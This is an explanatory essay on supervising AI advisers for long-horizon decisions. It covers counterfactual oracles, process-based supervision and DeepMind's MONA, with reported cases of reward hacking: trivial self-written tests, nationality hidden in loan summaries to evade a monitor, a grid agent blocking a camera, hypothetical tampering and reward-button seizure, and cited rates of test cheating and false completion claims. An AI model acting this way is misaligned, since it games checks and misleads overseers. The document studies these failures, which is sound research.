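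In a 2022 exchange, Christiano described a developer who judges an AI system's code by running it, monitoring the computing resources it uses and reading what users say in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides errors or fakes user reports. The developer may discover the tampering weeks later and train the system against it. The system could then learn either not to tamper or not to tamper in ways the developer would eventually discover, since both lessons fit the new examples equally well. In the second case, the developer has taught a system with a one-hour task to take account of what happens weeks later. Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of significant tampering problems if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

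Critics answered that a firm whose AI system fakes reports will lose money, as it would with a dishonest employee, and will therefore investigate thoroughly. They also suggested giving separate systems simple targets, such as rewarding one for writing code and another for finding bugs, while managers make decisions using figures they understand. Christiano was fairly optimistic about such checks but doubted that managers could judge an argument between systems with far more knowledge than they have.

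The critics have a good point about failures that show up in the accounts within a year. But a ten-year policy has no equivalent of a firm's self-interest, because the minister who asked for the advice may have left office long before anyone finds the false figures.

### An adviser that earns its reward when nobody reads the answer

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, since some forecasts make themselves come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove the incentive to make such forecasts.

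1. The user asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle writes its answer. A random draw then decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer from everyone.
3. If the draw hides the answer, a program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then does the user read the answer.

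The oracle can't gain any reward by influencing readers, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle. They tested the idea with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. For example, a company might earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. If people do read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast 6, and when that forecast was published, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

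A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would look for a forecast y that makes itself true:

y = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6y, which gives y = 10.5.

The company would then earn exactly 10.5 and the forecast would look perfect, even though publishing it had added 4.5 to the profit. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to explain the fix, which is the counterfactual design. In this design, the actual state of the world doesn't affect the system's reward, so the system has no incentive to influence that state.

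Users also want a warning to forecast what would happen if it were not given. In the earlier hospital example, a program rewarded based only on its hidden warnings would keep forecasting a 50% risk for patients who need treatment, instead of learning from successful treatments that those patients were safe.

The method is harder to apply to the ten-year policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the draw hides the answer. The government would therefore have to adopt some policies without seeing the advice on them, and the reward would still take ten years to arrive. If the draw hides one answer in 100, the method produces only 100 rewards from 10,000 questions. The program that checks the outcome must also be safe from tampering.

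When an answer is hidden, the user must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people act on the second one's advice. A ministry would find this rule hard to keep on a major question, especially if it could ask another company's AI system within a minute. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the system's model of the world, so users never lose one. But users would have to trust that model, because there would be no real cases without an answer to compare it with.

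Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". To reward advice on which research project to fund, they suggest funding the recommended project and another picked at random, then comparing the two. A government could do the same with training schemes. But an adviser that can only say "yes" or "no" can't explain its reasons, and an official who can't wait ten years for the results has little other than those reasons to check.

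### Rewarding steps that a supervisor approves

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing for Ought, argued in 2022 for process-based supervision, which rewards steps and reasoning that a supervisor approves before the outcome is known. People already trust some work because of the process behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, rather than because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

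Ought's main example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The adviser would first make the question precise, then search for studies and assess whether each one was randomised, involved similar people and had serious flaws. It would discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A supervisor can check each of these steps the same day. The government's adviser could do the same with trials of job training.

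Ought also compares three ways to build an adviser for business decisions. A developer could train it on the returns from past trades, product launches and hiring decisions. She could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, judges good before the results are known. Or she could combine the two, using forecasts of long-term results to choose between options that the supervisor finds about equally good. The combination seems best suited to the government, because forecasts would influence the decision only after a person had ruled out the bad options.

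A supervisor can approve sound reasoning and still get a wrong answer. In 2011 a careful official would have approved a report finding that the housing vouchers had no clear effect on earnings, because the younger children's gains were not discovered until four years later. A supervisor who rewarded an adviser for predicting those gains in 2011 would also have had to reward advisers who ignored the evidence.

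### How MONA works

*MONA* is short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed the method for AI systems that work in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step for what it earns and for what all later steps earn:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds the supervisor's approval a₁:

r₁ + a₁

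The approval is the supervisor's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. Suppose the government's adviser first proposes how to measure employment and then runs the training scheme. If the adviser is trained in the ordinary way, choosing an easy measure is rewarded later, when the scheme meets it. With MONA, the reward for that choice depends only on the supervisor's opinion of the measure. MONA also avoids credit assignment, because each step gets its own reward.

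Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. After ordinary training, Gemini wrote correct but trivial tests, and its programs passed these but did badly on a separate set of good tests. After training with MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. Because Gemini could already solve such tasks, the researchers had told it at the start to be a bad programmer, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.

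In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 with expenses of $61,113 favourably, but for an English teacher with the same figures it stressed how little money was left. Its accuracy was higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, the model was about as accurate as possible without that information.

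The loan test is weaker evidence that models learn to evade a monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a simple grid game with two blocks. An agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in, but the agent could push one block in front of the camera and then score with both. This raised its total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, and those trained with MONA did not.

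### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the decision-making model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary was approved if that decision was correct. The summaries again contained hidden information about nationality, because a slanted summary led the frozen model to the profitable decision. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the supervisor, not on the results of carrying it out.

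This is a problem for a developer who wants a forecasting system to do the supervisor's job. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the supervisor to reward the trick. A forecaster trained on measured results could likewise favour a job-training plan because it predicts that the employment figures will be manipulated. To catch this, the supervisor would have to ask for and read the reasons behind each forecast, which is slower than using the forecast alone.

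### What a developer gives up

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. A supervisor judging each move beforehand would probably have rejected it. A policy adviser trained on approval would similarly lose any good ideas that its supervisors couldn't recognise.

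In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues judged that AI systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first. Christiano expects commercial pressure to work against process-based supervision, because managers find it extremely useful to run an engineer's code instead of only reading it, and more so the better the engineer is. A commenter on Ought's post similarly objected that a company with a working step-by-step system would face strong pressure to tune the whole system to its results. This pressure is weaker for ten-year policies, because there are hardly any results to tune to.

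MONA also does not prevent flattery. It removes the incentive to prepare a trick in one step and benefit from it in a later one, but an adviser can write a flattering memo in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining MONA with other methods. One such method, by Liang and colleagues, shows raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it, which should make flattery less effective. Farquhar and colleagues object that this brings outcomes back into the approval signal. A developer therefore has to choose between raters who can be fooled by a memo and measurements that an AI system can manipulate over time.

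### From quick questions to slow ones

The remaining option is to train the adviser on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expects developers to do this, because trial and error over years is too slow to shape a system much. He and Christiano have disagreed about what such a system would learn.

Christiano thinks skills may well carry over to longer horizons. Training that can handle tasks lasting from a second to a month has covered about six orders of magnitude in time. Going from a month to two years adds only about one more, and going to ten years adds two. Ngo replies that the long version of a task is often a different task. For example, increasing someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them things, but doing it over a year may mean making new discoveries. He allows that prediction may be an exception, since it is much the same activity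 at any horizon.

If Ngo is right, forecasting skill should carry over to longer forecasts more easily than to advice. Even for forecasts, the evidence is mixed. In Tetlock's long-range study, knowledge of nuclear programmes was still useful after 25 years, but knowledge of borders had lost most of its value. In the existential-risk tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on the long-term risks. To advise the government, a system also has to compare what would happen with and without a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones.

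Honesty may not carry over even if skill does. As long as raters can't be fooled, a system that learns to follow its instructions behaves the same way in training as one that learns to do whatever gets a high rating. Ngo thinks learning to follow instructions is more natural, because early in training the system sees instructions constantly and is bad at fooling people. He also expects society to examine AI systems in use far more thoroughly than developers can examine each training example, perhaps with whole academic disciplines, so a trick that worked on raters would often fail later.

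Christiano answered that longer examinations still measure how good the work looks, but over a longer period. If developers keep whichever system does best after a year, they may select one that fools people for a year. He thought developers who really tried would have between a 25% and a 75% chance of getting an honest system. Neither he nor Ngo claimed to know how AI systems generalise, and both thought researchers had studied the question too little.

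Some evidence on AI honesty comes from tasks that a system cannot complete. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' published figures. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed the task in 29% of attempts. According to the paper, such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Predicting a policy's effects ten years ahead may be nearly impossible too, and an honest adviser would have to say so.

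### Did people train for the Moon?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how people could safely hand over to AI the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He argues that training on distant results, such as whether a business strategy made money, takes a long time and that there are few such results to learn from. A commenter replied that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings.

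The commenter imagined an owner who gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if she can one day withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, she waits a year before pressing it, so that lawyers, accountants and the police have time to find any wrongdoing. If the system already has business skills and its goal is to get the button pressed, one distant reward could be enough to motivate it. Teaching it those skills would take thousands of results, because each one depends so much on luck.

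The commenter didn't think this would make AI systems safe. A system whose goal was to have the button pressed would do good work until it could seize the button, and nobody can train against that failure by waiting for it to happen. In Carlsmith's summary, the method would work for many things but not for alignment.

The Moon landing is a good example of skills carrying over to a long project, but the engineers could test rockets and spacecraft along the way, and it was clear what counted as success. The government can't test year ten of its policy in year one, and its officials may still disagree in 2036 about whether the policy succeeded.

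### Deferring to advisers

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a more extreme case, in which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of making later systems safe, including the strategic decisions. Redwood thinks such systems would need good judgment even in areas with little or no feedback. It suggests testing their behaviour and improving them without overfitting to the tests. Some tests would have to show that good work carries over to tasks that nobody can check.

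The proposal assumes that the systems aren't faking good behaviour during the tests, which Redwood treats as a separate problem. The proposal recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because these are easier for people to oversee. It suggests the judgment of top human experts as a reasonable target. Given a good start, it estimates a chance of perhaps more than 90% that the systems would manage the risks with about a month's lead. The estimate is informal, and the same post calls a rushed handover hugely risky.

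Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more doubtful. They discuss a laboratory that asks AI systems whether its next model is safe, which is close to the question of whether to delay a release. Human reviewers make systematic mistakes on such questions, and training AI systems for the reviewers' approval removes only the errors they notice. In physics, later experiments usually expose the errors that reviewers miss, but here the laboratory might learn of its mistake by deploying a dangerous model.

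A laboratory can misjudge a new model's safety even if each piece of evidence is sound. Suppose it starts with even odds that the model is safe, and ten studies each double those odds. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 and the risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case they provide no evidence about safety. The risk is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is fifty times as high. Studies by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions.

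A developer could train advisers on tasks with known answers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer can't measure how well the advisers' skill carries over to a task whose results she can't judge. They suggest using substitutes, such as research problems that scientists solved after the model's knowledge cutoff, or questions that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't.

Researchers could do the same with policy. They could give a model the first-year results of many trials whose later results appeared after its training cutoff, and ask which programmes a government should keep. Running the test before and after training the model on forecasting questions would show directly whether forecasting skill improves its advice. But the results would only cover advice on programmes like those in the trials, which might have little in common with a laboratory's decision about a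 new kind of model.

### A good record and a rare decision

If an adviser has made 1,000 recommendations without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit holds only if the next recommendation is similar to the earlier ones.

Now suppose that one question in 1,000 is like the laboratory's, and that on these rare questions the adviser gives a disaster a 1% chance when the true chance is 50%. On all other questions its forecasts are exactly right. Its average Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by

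0.49² ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.00024,

which is about a fortieth of the gap of 0.01 that took some 320 questions to detect. Someone who scored only the rare questions would need 16 of them for an even chance of a significant result, and it would take about 16,000 questions to collect that many. In a record of 1,000 questions, there is a 37% chance that the rare kind never came up at all.

The adviser may also behave differently when the stakes are high. It could be honest about elections but dishonest about whether to delay its own successor, and asking it more election questions would not reveal this. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". AI systems need to reject catastrophic options the first time they have a real chance to take them, and developers can't safely test this by giving them a real chance.

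Outcomes would also be a misleading guide to how well the adviser handles these rare questions. If it recommends a delay and the laboratory agrees, no disaster follows, whether or not the model was dangerous. If it recommends release and the model is safe, the advice looks good, even if the adviser ignored a serious risk. Until the first disaster, a reckless adviser and a careful one would both have records of releases that went well and delays that nobody can judge.
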